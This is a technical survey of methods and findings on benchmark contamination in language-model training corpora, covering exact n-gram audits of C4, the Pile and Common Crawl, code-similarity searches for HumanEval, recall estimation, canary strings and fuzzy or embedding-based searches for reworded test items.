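Researchers have checked open corpora for benchmark data since at least 2021, using different benchmarks and match rules each time. Their results range from no matches to a complete test set. The match rate for a single benchmark can differ a hundredfold between two crawls a month apart.

### The C4 audit

Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for complete fields of test items, such as a whole question or reference answer, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. They reported matches that contain the answer separately from matches that contain only the input.

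| Test set | What the model has to do | Text searched for | Found in C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIFU-short | Summarise a Reddit post in one line | Reference summary | 24.9% of 79,740 |
| XSum | Summarise a news article in one sentence | Reference summary | 15.5% of 11,334 |
| AMR-to-text | Turn a diagram of a sentence's meaning into the sentence | Reference sentence | 10.4% of 1,371 |
| LAMA Google-RE | Fill in the missing word in a statement of fact | Completed statement | 5.7% of 5,528 |
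| LAMA T-REx | The same | Completed statement | 4.6% of 34,014 |
| WikiBio | Write a biography from a table of facts | Reference biography | 3.7% of 72,831 |
| TIFU-long | Summarise a Reddit post at greater length | Reference summary | 1.9% of 42,139 |

Single-sentence answers matched more often than longer ones, as expected from a search that fails if a single word differs. Some matches were too specific to be stock phrases, such as an XSum summary in C4 reporting that rugby's governing body had approved the takeover of the Bradford Bulls club. XSum's summaries come from BBC news articles, so C4 could contain this sentence without containing any of the dataset's files.

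The team also searched C4 for the inputs of GLUE, a group of language-understanding tests. The highest and lowest match rates both came from QNLI, in which the model decides whether a Wikipedia sentence contains the answer to a question. C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences but only 1.8% of the questions. Wikipedia is one of C4's largest sources, and people wrote the questions for the dataset.

Copies of the test files for GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE, were easy to find on GitHub, so Dodge and colleagues searched the unfiltered crawl behind C4 for phrases from these files and read the matching documents. None of the documents was a copy of a dataset. The overlap in that 2019 crawl therefore seems to have come from web text that the benchmarks reused, though a search for selected phrases could have missed a copy.

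### WIMBD's search of four corpora

Elazar and colleagues covered many more benchmarks. They started with the 279 datasets that PromptSource has prompts for, and left out those that had no test split, couldn't be downloaded automatically or didn't suit their all-fields rule. They then searched C4, OSCAR, the Pile and RedPajama for the remaining 82.

Only 15 of the 82 datasets had a match rate of 5% or more in any of the corpora. RedPajama had the most overlap, with more than half of the test items for eight of those 15 datasets and every test item of COPA, a benchmark about causes and effects. A rate of 100% suggests that the corpus contains a copy of the whole test set rather than scattered quotations. The copy may have come from GitHub, since Dodge's team had found COPA's test file there and RedPajama includes GitHub code.

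The Pile had lower rates, but it contained items from two SuperGLUE tests and from AESLC, in which the model writes the subject line of an email. AESLC's emails come from the energy company Enron's email archive, which is also one of the Pile's sources.

The team describes the other 67 datasets as absent from the corpora. However, their chart had a 5% cutoff, so some of these datasets may be present at lower rates. WinoGrande, a large set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, didn't appear in any of the four corpora.

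### The CONDA database

The organisers of a 2024 workshop on data contamination collected other researchers' findings in a public database instead of running a new search. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) summarises the 566 entries that 23 contributors had submitted by 23 June 2024. Each entry gives the benchmark, the corpus or model that contains it, the percentage of each split found there, and the detection method.

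The report's totals are slightly inconsistent. It lists 432 cases of contamination and 144 cases where a check found none, which sum to 576. It also gives the number of contaminated corpora and models as 91 in one place and 42 in another, but 91 is the number of benchmark datasets.

Any rate above zero counts as contamination in the database. By this standard, contributors reported overlap with 35 test sets in C4, 32 in RedPajama, 30 in the Pile and 29 in OSCAR, but only six in Common Crawl. C4 is a filtered part of one Common Crawl release, so Common Crawl must overlap with at least as many test sets. The counts therefore mostly reflect which corpora people have checked. The lists for the other four corpora are largely the same, which suggests that a few surveys supplied most of the entries.

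The database is useful for finding out whether someone has already reported overlap for a benchmark, but a missing entry may only mean that nobody has submitted a result. Sainz and colleagues warn that the evidence is hard to compare because the methods behind it differ so much, and they advise users to check how each result was obtained.

The database's entry for HumanEval shows why this advice matters. It lists the benchmark as present in the Pile, but HumanEval came out in 2021, after the Pile's makers had finished collecting data. The entry must therefore refer to older code or text that resembles HumanEval's tasks closely enough to count as a match under some rule, rather than to a leaked copy of the benchmark.

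### The infini-gram mini study

Xu and colleagues ran the largest of these checks, on the test sets of 24 benchmarks. They sampled 1,000 items from each of the larger test sets and counted an item as dirty if at least 80% of its 50-character windows occurred in the corpus. Their bulletin, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, gives dirty rates for the Pile, DCLM-baseline and the six Common Crawl releases from January to June 2025. The table shows some of these rates, in per cent.

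| Benchmark | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Pile | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.5 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 13.2 | 28.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 11.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 34.1 |
| OpenbookQA | 14.6 | 30.2 | 13.2 | 13.4 | 13.2 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 15.6 |
| SQuAD (passages only) | 2.7 | 33.0 | 10.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 2.8 | 40.1 |
| GPQA | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
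| GSM8K | 5.0 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| MGSM | 5.6 | 1.6 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 72.8 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| HumanEval | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team said it would keep adding new crawls, but in August 2026 the latest crawl in the bulletin was still the one from June 2025. Anyone can submit another benchmark for checking by uploading a file or naming a dataset on Hugging Face.

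For MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the rates are much higher in DCLM-baseline than in any single crawl. Liu attributes this to the corpus being a high-quality selection from about a decade of crawls. The DCLM quality filter probably contributes too, since Godey and colleagues found that it ranks MMLU items near the top.

Many of the results are zero because the corpus's text was collected before the benchmark came out. The Pile's text ends in 2020 and DCLM-baseline's in 2022, so neither can contain copies of GPQA, AIME 2024 or LiveCodeBench, all released later.

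The number of questions checked affects how much readers can conclude from a rate. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each dirty problem adds 3.3 percentage points, and a rate of 40% means 12 dirty problems. GPQA's 2.7% in June also means 12 dirty questions, but out of 448. DCLM-baseline's 28.4% for MMLU comes from a sample of 1,000 questions, so its margin of error is about plus or minus three percentage points.

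A benchmark with a dirty rate of zero can also have partial matches, which are common for programming benchmarks. Liu's detailed counts show no dirty LiveCodeBench items in any corpus, but 167 to 274 of the 880 items were suspicious (20% to 80% of windows matched) in each 2025 crawl. In the June crawl, 77 of HumanEval's 164 items were suspicious and none was dirty.

The published figures contain a few inconsistencies. For GSM8K in DCLM-baseline, the main table in Liu's dissertation gives 5.0%, but the detailed counts give 4 items out of 1,000. That matches the bulletin's 0.4%, so the 5.0% is probably an error. For January, the bulletin gives 5.0%, but the detailed counts give 76 items, or 7.6%.

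### What the hits contain

A dirty rate doesn't show whether the matching page also contained the answer. To find out, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort the dirty items from three of the corpora into four types. For each item, their program took the 50-character string that was rarest in the corpus and retrieved one match with 400 characters of text on either side. GPT-4o-mini then compared this extract with the item.

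| Type of hit | Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and correct answer, as in the benchmark | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| Question, with the answer in ordinary prose | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| False positive | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

(The columns add up to between 96.6% and 98.2%.)

False positives are rare and mostly involve very short questions. For instance, the CommonsenseQA question "Where do you buy vegetables?" also occurs in an unrelated page of dialogue.

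The reported share of questions without answers may be too high, because the model would miss an answer key more than 400 characters from the question. The program also examined only one match per item, so it could have picked a page without the answer when another page had it.

Reading-comprehension items may distort the results in the other direction. By Liu's counts, 493 of the roughly 1,740 dirty items in DCLM-baseline came from SQuAD and CoQA, and the team had searched only for the passages from these benchmarks. A SQuAD answer is always a phrase from the passage, so the model could have found the "correct answer" in an extract that didn't include the question and placed the item in the first category.

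The team also traced seven hits to the original pages. The OpenbookQA hit is from the Pile, and the other six are from the January 2025 crawl.

| Benchmark | Page | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | The Art of Problem Solving website, which publishes the exam problems | Yes |
| MMLU | A site with multiple-choice questions on related subjects | Yes |
| OpenbookQA | A research paper that uses the question as an example | Yes, in prose |
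| GPQA | A blog post that quotes a test question | No |
| SWE-bench | A site that records proposed changes to software | No |
| BIG-Bench Hard | The history of changes to a Hugging Face project, where the item is an example for use in prompts | No |
| GSM8K | A Hugging Face dataset with wrong solutions | No |

The GSM8K page belongs to a newer benchmark that tests whether models can spot mistakes, using GSM8K questions with faulty solution steps and wrong final answers. Liu identifies this benchmark as the main source of GSM8K's dirty items. A model that memorised these solutions in training could even score lower on GSM8K.

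### How to read the jump in GSM8K's rate

GSM8K's dirty rate was 0.7% in the April 2025 crawl, 74.2% in May and 7.3% in June. A single page could cause such a jump, because an item counts as dirty whether its text occurs once or a thousand times. GSM8K's 1,319 test questions total roughly 300,000 characters, which fits in one data file or one long web page. If the crawler fetched such a page in May but not in June, the rate would rise and then fall. The number of websites quoting these problems is very unlikely to have risen a hundredfold and fallen again within two months.

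The detailed counts support this explanation. In the May crawl, 742 of the 1,000 sampled questions were dirty, 210 were suspicious and 48 were clean. Scattered quotations are unlikely to make 95% of a test set dirty or suspicious, but a complete copy with small formatting differences would, since a few changed characters can move a short question from dirty to suspicious.

MGSM provides a further check because its 250 problems come from GSM8K's test set. The rates for MGSM and GSM8K rise and fall together in most months, so the team probably tested MGSM's English version, which has the same wording as GSM8K. In May, 72.8% of MGSM problems were dirty, close to GSM8K's 74.2%, which suggests the source covered the whole test set.

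In the March crawl, by contrast, 35.6% of MGSM was dirty but only 6.9% of GSM8K. A random sample of 1,000 GSM8K questions would include about 190 of the 250 MGSM problems. If 35.6% of those were dirty, the sample would contain about 67 dirty MGSM problems, close to the 69 dirty questions the team found. Nearly all of GSM8K's hits in March could therefore be MGSM problems, perhaps from a page that contained part of MGSM and no other GSM8K questions.

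The faulty-solutions dataset explains many of the January hits, but the team's published examples don't include a page from the May crawl. To look for the source, an investigator could take a distinctive string from each of about ten GSM8K questions, search the May crawl for each string with the public search service, and compare the web addresses of the matching documents. If the same address keeps coming up, it probably explains the jump, and a developer who uses the crawl can remove the page.

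Other benchmarks have similar jumps. SQuAD went from 2.7% in January to 33.0% in February and back to 10.1% in March, while OpenbookQA briefly doubled to 30.2% in February. These jumps may also come from a small number of pages.

Rates vary this much because each crawl is a different sample of the web. *July 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2025) reports that the July release contains 2.42 billion pages, 763 million of them at URLs that Common Crawl had not visited before. The fall in GSM8K's rate between May and June is therefore not evidence that anyone removed the questions from the web.

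Developers also usually combine many crawls; the Olmo 3 team combined 104. The bulletin's six monthly rates for GSM8K average about 16%, but a corpus made from all six crawls would have a rate of at least 74.2% before filtering, because every item that is dirty in one crawl is also dirty in the combined text.

The 74.2% doesn't apply to a model whose developers collected their data before May 2025, since they can't have used that crawl. Developers who did use it may have filtered out the page, for example by excluding huggingface.co, as Microsoft AI does. A low rate doesn't rule out contamination either, since a model trained on the April crawl may still have learned GSM8K questions from GitHub files, instruction datasets or mid-training data, none of which the bulletin covers.

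## Finding out what an exact search missed

A search that finds nothing shows only that certain exact strings are absent from the indexed text. A test question may still be in the corpus with different punctuation, on a page whose formulas disappeared during text extraction, or in a file that the index doesn't cover. Anyone relying on an empty result needs to know how often the search misses copies that are in the corpus.

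### Why a copy fails to match

The table gives an invented example for each common cause, with `\n` standing for a line break.

| Cause | In the benchmark | In the indexed text |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction drops a formula | `Solve $x^2 = 49$ for x > 0.` | `Solve for x > 0.` |
| Extraction flattens code | `for x in xs:\n    total += x` | `for x in xs: total += x` |
| Different case and punctuation | `Who built Harle Bridge?` | `WHO BUILT HARLE BRIDGE` |
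| Reordered options | `(A) five (B) seven (C) nine` | `a) nine b) seven c) five` |
| Another way of writing the LaTeX | `$\frac{m}{n}$` | `\(m/n\)` |
| A page break in the middle | `did Harle Bridge have after the flood` | `did Harle\nPage 12\nBridge have after the flood` |
| Source missing from the index | A data file on GitHub with the whole item | Nothing, because the index covers only web pages |

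Two corpora made from the same web pages can contain different text if different programs extracted it. Xu and colleagues used Resiliparse to extract the text of their 2025 crawls. A developer who uses another program on the same pages may keep formulas and line breaks that are missing from the infini-gram mini index.

Searching for several versions of each item helps with most of these causes. Multiple-choice questions are best searched without their options. For maths problems, the longest run of ordinary words between two formulas is a good search string. Shorter strings are also less likely to cross a page break, though they match more unrelated text. If the source is missing from the index, no search string will help, so the investigator has to find another index or obtain the files.

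Differences in formatting alone can make a dirty item count as clean. Anthropic's 2025 system card for its model Claude Opus 4.5 includes an AIME problem about sets of divisors of 2025. With dollar signs around every mathematical expression, as is usual in LaTeX, the problem has 312 characters and yields 48 windows of the 50-character length that Xu and colleagues use. A web page with the same text but no dollar signs would match only eight of them. If nothing else in the corpus matched, η would be 17% and the item would count as clean.

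Anthropic noticed that Claude gave the correct answer to an AIME problem, 237, even though its working ended with the sum of 27,903 and 32,768, which is 60,671. The company then found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in its training data, despite having filtered the data for exact and approximate matches. It warns that such filters can miss documents because of differences in formatting.

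### HumanEval in web pages and in code

HumanEval has 164 Python tasks, each with a description and a reference solution. The *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* reports dirty rates near zero, including 0% for the Pile, based on exact searches for the descriptions.

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched for the reference solutions instead. They used the GitHub files in the Pile and about 60 GB of Python code from The Stack, and they measured similarity in two ways:

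- **Surface similarity** is based on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. The program compared each solution with every stretch of code of the same length.
- **Structural similarity** comes from Dolos, a tool that teachers use to detect plagiarised code. It converts each program into a tree that represents its structure, ignoring spacing and the names of variables, and measures how much two trees have in common.

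Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the team used the higher one. Running Dolos on all the Python files for the MBPP benchmark alone would have taken about 520,000 processor hours, so the team ran it only on the 500 programs with the highest surface similarity to each solution. A copy with many renamed variables might not be among those 500.

Surface similarity and structural similarity each find copies that the other misses. An exact search for the whole solution would have missed both of the following examples. For one MBPP task, The Stack contains nearly the same program as the reference solution, but most of it is commented out (marked as text for the computer to ignore). The pair scores 91 for surface similarity and zero for structural similarity. For another task, the solution has `len(data) == len(set(data))` where the program in The Stack has `len(graph) == len(set(graph))`, and the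 pair scores 79 for surface similarity and 93 for structural similarity.

The results for HumanEval are far from zero:

| Similarity of the closest program | The Pile | The Stack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2% of tasks | 18.9% |
| Above 90 | 15.9% | 39.6% |
| Above 80 | 29.9% | 63.4% |

Both studies cover the Pile, so different corpora don't explain the gap between 0% and 12.2%. The Pile is older than HumanEval, so the perfect matches for 20 tasks can't be leaked copies. Most of these tasks call for short, common routines that programmers had already written in much the same way, and 16 of the 20 also have a perfect match in The Stack. Both results can be correct, because the Pile can contain many of the HumanEval solutions without containing any of the task descriptions.

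The Stack is newer, so it could also contain real copies. Its makers had removed text that matched HumanEval and MBPP, but Riddell and colleagues still found perfect scores for 31 HumanEval tasks. The exact filter either missed these solutions or was not designed to find them.

The team regards its figures as a minimum, because it searched for only one solution per task and only in part of each corpus. But some matches are false. One MBPP task asks for a function that counts the positive numbers in a list. Dolos gave a score of 100 to a function that counts the numbers that are zero or below, because the two programs have the same structure. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than reported.

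### Comparing a corpus search with a web search

An ordinary search engine can also find missed copies of test items. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026), a toolkit that looks for flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, automates this search. It sends a question and its correct answer to a search engine, and a language model then classifies each page in the results by whether it contains the question with the answer, the question alone, enough information to work out the answer, or nothing useful. Differences in capitalization and punctuation are ignored. A page that only covers the same facts doesn't count as contamination.

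To test the method, the team chose 229 questions from the training sets of 12 benchmarks, about half of which an earlier run had flagged. An annotator searched for each question on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Brave and found 123 online. A second annotator checked 50 of the questions and agreed with the first on 84%.

The team also looked up the same questions in six infini-gram indexes, flagging a question if its exact text occurred at least once. The table compares each method with the human labels. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

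κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The last column follows from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

| Method | Accuracy | Kappa | Questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search with GPT-5 as judge | 0.71 | 0.44 | 81 |
| infini-gram, OLMo 2 training data | 0.56 | 0.08 | 172 |
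| infini-gram, C4 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 217 |
| infini-gram, the Pile | 0.55 | 0.03 | 219 |
| infini-gram, RedPajama | 0.54 | 0.02 | 208 |
| infini-gram, Dolma 1.7 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 135 |
| infini-gram, DCLM-baseline | 0.52 | −0.03 | 206 |
| Flagging every question | 0.54 | 0 | 229 |

The web search was usually right when it flagged a question, but it found only 69 of the 123 that were online. For 45 of the 54 it missed, Google's API returned no results, so a better judge would not have caught them.

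Balepur and colleagues conclude that their method is better than infini-gram at detecting whether questions are online, and they point out that exact matching misses altered questions. Judging by its scores, however, infini-gram flagged far too many questions. The Pile is unlikely to contain the exact text of 219 of these 229 questions. They include questions from CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag and Social IQa, for which Xu and colleagues found dirty rates of 0.1% or less in the Pile.

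The labels may have been swapped. If so, the lookups found 10 of the questions in the Pile and 94 in Dolma 1.7, which would make sense because Dolma 1.7 includes the Flan collection of benchmark training data. Either way, these kappa values are not a good estimate of how much an infini-gram search misses. The comparison also counts a question as an error if it is on today's web but was never in the corpus.

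### Measuring the miss rate

An investigator can measure a search's recall, the share of existing copies that it finds, by testing it on items that are known to be in the corpus. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take about 100 questions from documents in the corpus, reading each document to confirm that the question is there.
2. Make several altered versions of each question, from small changes in punctuation to changed words.
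3. Search for every version with the same program and match rule as in the real check.
4. Count how many questions the program finds at each level of change.
5. Estimate how common each kind of change is among real copies, for example by reading copies that a web search or fuzzy search has found.

Altering the search string has nearly the same effect as altering the copy, so there is no need to rebuild the index. The unaltered questions test the script, which probably has a mistake if it doesn't find all of them.

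This procedure can't detect text lost during extraction, because it starts with text that has already been extracted. To test extraction, a developer can add web pages containing known questions to the raw data, run the usual extraction and filtering, and index the result as an extra shard.

Researchers who study memorisation also plant records, for a similar reason. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) explains that an auditor who inserts synthetic records into training data knows what they contain, how often they occur and where. But it warns that results for planted records may not apply to others. Similarly, a question planted on a tidy test page may be easier to find than one on a cluttered quiz site.

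#### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the test gives these results:

| Change | Found out of 100 | Share of real copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40% |
| Case, quotation marks or punctuation | 50 | 30% |
| Formulas or options in another format | 20 | 20% |
| Two words changed | 10 | 10% |

The overall recall is the average weighted by the last column:

0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.6

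The search flags 90 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, or 9%. The investigator reads the matches and finds that 90% are genuine, which is the search's precision. The corrected rate is

observed rate × precision / recall = 9% × 0.9 / 0.6 = 13.5%

The corpus therefore probably contains about 135 of the items, of which the search found 81. This estimate depends heavily on the shares in the last column. If 70% of real copies were unchanged and the other shares were half as large, recall would be 0.8 and the corrected rate about 10%. Reporting both figures is better than relying on one guess.

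The formula doesn't work when a search finds nothing, because any recall then gives a rate of zero. It makes more sense to ask how many copies could be there without a single hit. If a search with recall *R* has an independent chance of finding each of *k* copies, the probability of missing them all is

(1 − *R*)^*k*

If a search has a recall of 0.6, the chance that it misses all of four copies is less than 3%, so an empty result makes four or more copies unlikely. With a recall of 0.1, there must be 29 copies before the chance of missing them all falls below 5%.

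Copies of test items are often not independent. If a corpus contains a 1,000-item benchmark in a single file with an unusual format, an exact search may miss every item for the same reason. Trying a few other formats can therefore be more useful than searching for more items in the same format.

All these figures apply only to the kinds of change in the test. They say nothing about semantic duplicates, which need different search methods.

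### Canary strings

Some benchmark makers put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can search for it and exclude the documents that contain it. The blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from 2022, whose makers used a long hexadecimal number. Many later benchmarks included the same number in their own strings, so a filter for BIG-bench would also catch them.

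A canary string in a corpus comes either from a document that somebody marked or from one that quotes the marker. A document that quotes the marker may contain no test questions. *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* points out that the BIG-bench string also appears in blog posts about evaluations. An investigator who finds the string should open the document to see what else it contains.

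The same ambiguity arises when a model can recite the string. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Google's Gemini 3 reliably recites it, and infers that Google probably trained the model on a broad set of benchmark data. This inference goes further than the evidence, because the model could have learned the string from posts that quote it. The evidence that GPT-4's base model was trained on benchmark data is stronger. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (jmason.ie, 2024) reports that the model recited the string, as well as large portions of the code for four of 19 tasks. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI itself had reported that BIG-bench examples leaked into GPT-4's training data.

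Finding no canary string is much weaker evidence than finding one. Many benchmarks never had one, and people who copy a question onto a quiz site or into a new dataset usually leave it out. The evidence is even weaker if a developer has removed every document with the string, because a search for it will then find nothing even though the unmarked copies are still there.

Google filters its training data by searching for the benchmark questions themselves rather than for canary strings. In a reply to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini calls this a stronger filter because it also catches unmarked copies. The post objects that Google can search only for benchmarks it has thought of, whereas a shared canary string also covers obscure ones. Because the two methods catch different documents, there is a good case for using both, as Anthropic does.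 Anthropic also asks benchmark makers to add canary strings to their files and users to add them to model answers. Even so, the post reports that Claude Opus 4.5 can recite the BIG-bench string, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how it got past the filters.

### Reporting a search that found nothing

If a developer says only that a benchmark is not in the training data, readers cannot judge the search. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) gives the example of OpenAI's early results for GPT-4 on programming problems from the website Codeforces. OpenAI claimed that there was no contamination, but an outside researcher found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

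A useful report of a negative search states:

- which corpus and version the index covers, which training stages and file types are missing, and which program extracted the text
- which benchmark, split and fields the investigator searched for, and how many items
- the match rule, including any normalisation, and the alternative versions of each item
- how many requests failed, and whether the search found strings known to be in the corpus
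- the recall for each kind of change, with the number of test items
- how many items had partial matches below the threshold
- whether the investigator searched for a canary string, and whether anyone had already filtered the corpus for it

For the invented benchmark above, a report of an empty result might read: "We searched the web pages of corpus X, but not its code, for the questions from all 1,000 test items and found none. As a check, we ran the same search on copies of test questions. It found all 100 unchanged copies, half of those with different punctuation and a tenth of those with two changed words. We did not look for reworded copies or translations."

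## Searching for reworded copies

If someone fully rewords a test question, an exact search will probably miss it, but a model can still learn the answer from it. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured how much such copies can raise a score. They had a language model reword test items and asked for another version whenever an n-gram filter still found a match. In one GSM8K problem, ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day" became ducks that "produce 16 eggs each day". They then trained small models on the reworded items.

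| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

Translations worked too. After training on a Chinese version of the MMLU test set, the Llama model scored 80.9%.

The MMLU models went through the reworded test set 16 times, which is far more exposure than they would get from a web corpus, where a reworded question is one text among billions. The results show that a training set can pass an n-gram filter and still make a benchmark's scores unreliable, but they don't show how often this happens.

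### Why a similarity score is not enough

An alternative to matching words is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Yang and colleagues tested this on MMLU questions from three subjects, using 100 pairs of an original question and its reworded version, and 100 random pairs. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the subjects. F1 combines precision and recall. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the method found no reworded copies.

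| Method | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Matching runs of 10 words | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from a model without multilingual training | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Embeddings from a multilingual model | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1 |
| Embeddings, then GPT-4 as judge | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

The zeros for n-grams are expected, because the team had kept rewording the questions until an n-gram filter found nothing. With embeddings, it is hard to choose one similarity threshold for all subjects. Unrelated algebra questions resemble each other much more than unrelated sociology questions do, so a threshold low enough to catch reworded sociology questions also flags many algebra questions that are not copies.

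Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to pick out the most similar training texts for each test item. GPT-4 then judged whether each one was a reworded copy. They found copies of 31 of HumanEval's 164 tasks in a 4 GB sample of The Stack, and of 14 tasks in a 16 GB sample of RedPajama's code. They also found copies of 21 tasks in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 coding instructions that an OpenAI model had generated. For CodeAlpaca, they gave GPT-4 only the most similar text for each task, so the count is probably too low.

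### Searching word by word with SoftMatcha 2

Embedding a whole corpus takes a lot of computation. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of fuzzy search that needs less. It keeps the suffix array of an exact search and adds word vectors, which are embeddings of single words. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. If each word in a ten-word phrase had 20 possible substitutes, there would be about 10 trillion phrases to look up. SoftMatcha 2 avoids most of them by building the phrases one word at a time. For the query "olympics gold medal", it works as follows:

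1. The program lists the words that are similar enough to "olympics", such as "olympic" and "paralympics". It looks each one up in the suffix array and drops any that the corpus doesn't contain.
2. It extends each remaining word with words similar to "gold", which gives phrases such as "olympic silver". It drops the phrases that never occur.
3. It does the same with words similar to "medal" and returns the phrases that are left.

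Most word combinations never occur in any text, so the list stays short. With this and two smaller shortcuts, each extra word in the query multiplies the number of lookups by about 2.3 instead of 5.2. If those rates held over ten words, the search would need more than 3,000 times as many lookups without the shortcuts.

The program scores each phrase by comparing it with the query word by word. If *c*ᵢ is the similarity between the words in position *i*, the score is

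1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1−*c*ᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000

This score is slightly below the similarity of the worst-matching pair of words. For example, the similarity is 0.63 between "bronze" and "gold" and 0.85 between "medals" and "medal", so "bronze medals" scores 0.62 against "gold medal". The program also allows added or missing words, with a small penalty for words like "the" and a larger penalty for words that carry more information.

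Word-vector similarity doesn't distinguish synonyms from alternatives such as "gold" and "silver". "Olympics silver medalist" scores 0.85 against "olympics gold medalist", almost as high as the spelling "medallist" at 0.89. A person therefore has to read the hits to see which ones keep the original meaning.

On FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, half of the test queries took less than 0.09 seconds and 95% took less than 0.28 seconds. The speed comes partly from a redesigned suffix array that keeps a coarse outline of the index in memory, so each lookup needs only one read from disk. The index takes up 21.6 TB, including the text, and took 54 hours to build. A check of 1,000 questions with 50 ten-word strings each would take about 75 minutes at the median speed.

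### What the fuzzy search added

Yoneda and colleagues then checked FineWeb-Edu for 2,564 items from seven benchmarks. Their rule resembles the one for infini-gram mini, with the same 80% threshold for dirty items. But its windows are 10 tokens long instead of 50 characters, and a window matches any phrase with a score of at least 0.6.

Exact matching alone flagged 338 items, or 13.2%. The fuzzy search added 36 more, or 1.4%. The team read all 36 and accepted 29 as real:

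- In 18 cases, the team judged that the corpus contained text with the same meaning as the item. Many of these differ from the benchmark by only a comma or a small word, so an exact search that ignored punctuation would have found some of them.
- In 11 cases, the corpus had the same problem with different numbers, which the team calls template leakage. A MATH problem gives the sum of two numbers as 25 and their difference as 11, and asks for the larger number. FineWeb-Edu has the problem with 139 and 19, followed by the solution.

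There is no clear line between a real case and a false positive. The team counted a page about the value of 163/4 as template leakage for the question "What is 123 / 8?", but rejected a page with a solution to *x* + 7 = 19 as a match for 3*x* + 5 = 29. One of the 18 accepted matches pairs a benchmark question about which form of energy can travel through a vacuum with a web page question about which form cannot. A stricter reader would accept fewer than 29 cases.

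SoftMatcha 2 also compares only single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States". It would find a copy of the Harle Bridge question with "brick" in place of "stone", but not the question about a viaduct and a river in spate, which has a different structure.

### Searching for the same task

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training texts that pose the same task as a benchmark test item, whatever the wording. They call training on such texts soft contamination. They count a training text as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the text is enough to solve the item. They searched the training data of Olmo 3 in three steps.

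The team embedded a random 1% of the pre-training and mid-training data and all of the post-training data (less than 5 GB), about 260 GB of text in total. One of their tables lists the pre-training data as 6 TB, but 1% of that would be only 60 GB. The 6 probably means trillions of tokens, since 1% of 6 trillion tokens would be about 240 GB.

**Retrieval.** For each benchmark item, they calculated its cosine similarity to every training text. This measures whether two embeddings point in the same direction:

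cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

From the most similar 0.1% of each of the five datasets, they took either the top 100 texts or a random 100.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash classified each pair of training text and test item, counting it as a duplicate if the training text posed the same task or a harder one that included it. The larger Gemini 3 Pro then checked that the training text in each flagged pair supplied the method needed for the test item.

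The judging step is necessary even for very similar texts, because only 60% to 85% of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. Almost no pairs below 0.35 were duplicates.

#### What they found

The team searched for semantic duplicates of items in two programming benchmarks, MBPP (short Python tasks) and CodeForces (competition problems). All of the MBPP items and 75.9% of the CodeForces items had at least one duplicate among their top 100 matches. For CodeForces, checking only the closest match would have found duplicates for just 28.4% of problems. Easier problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

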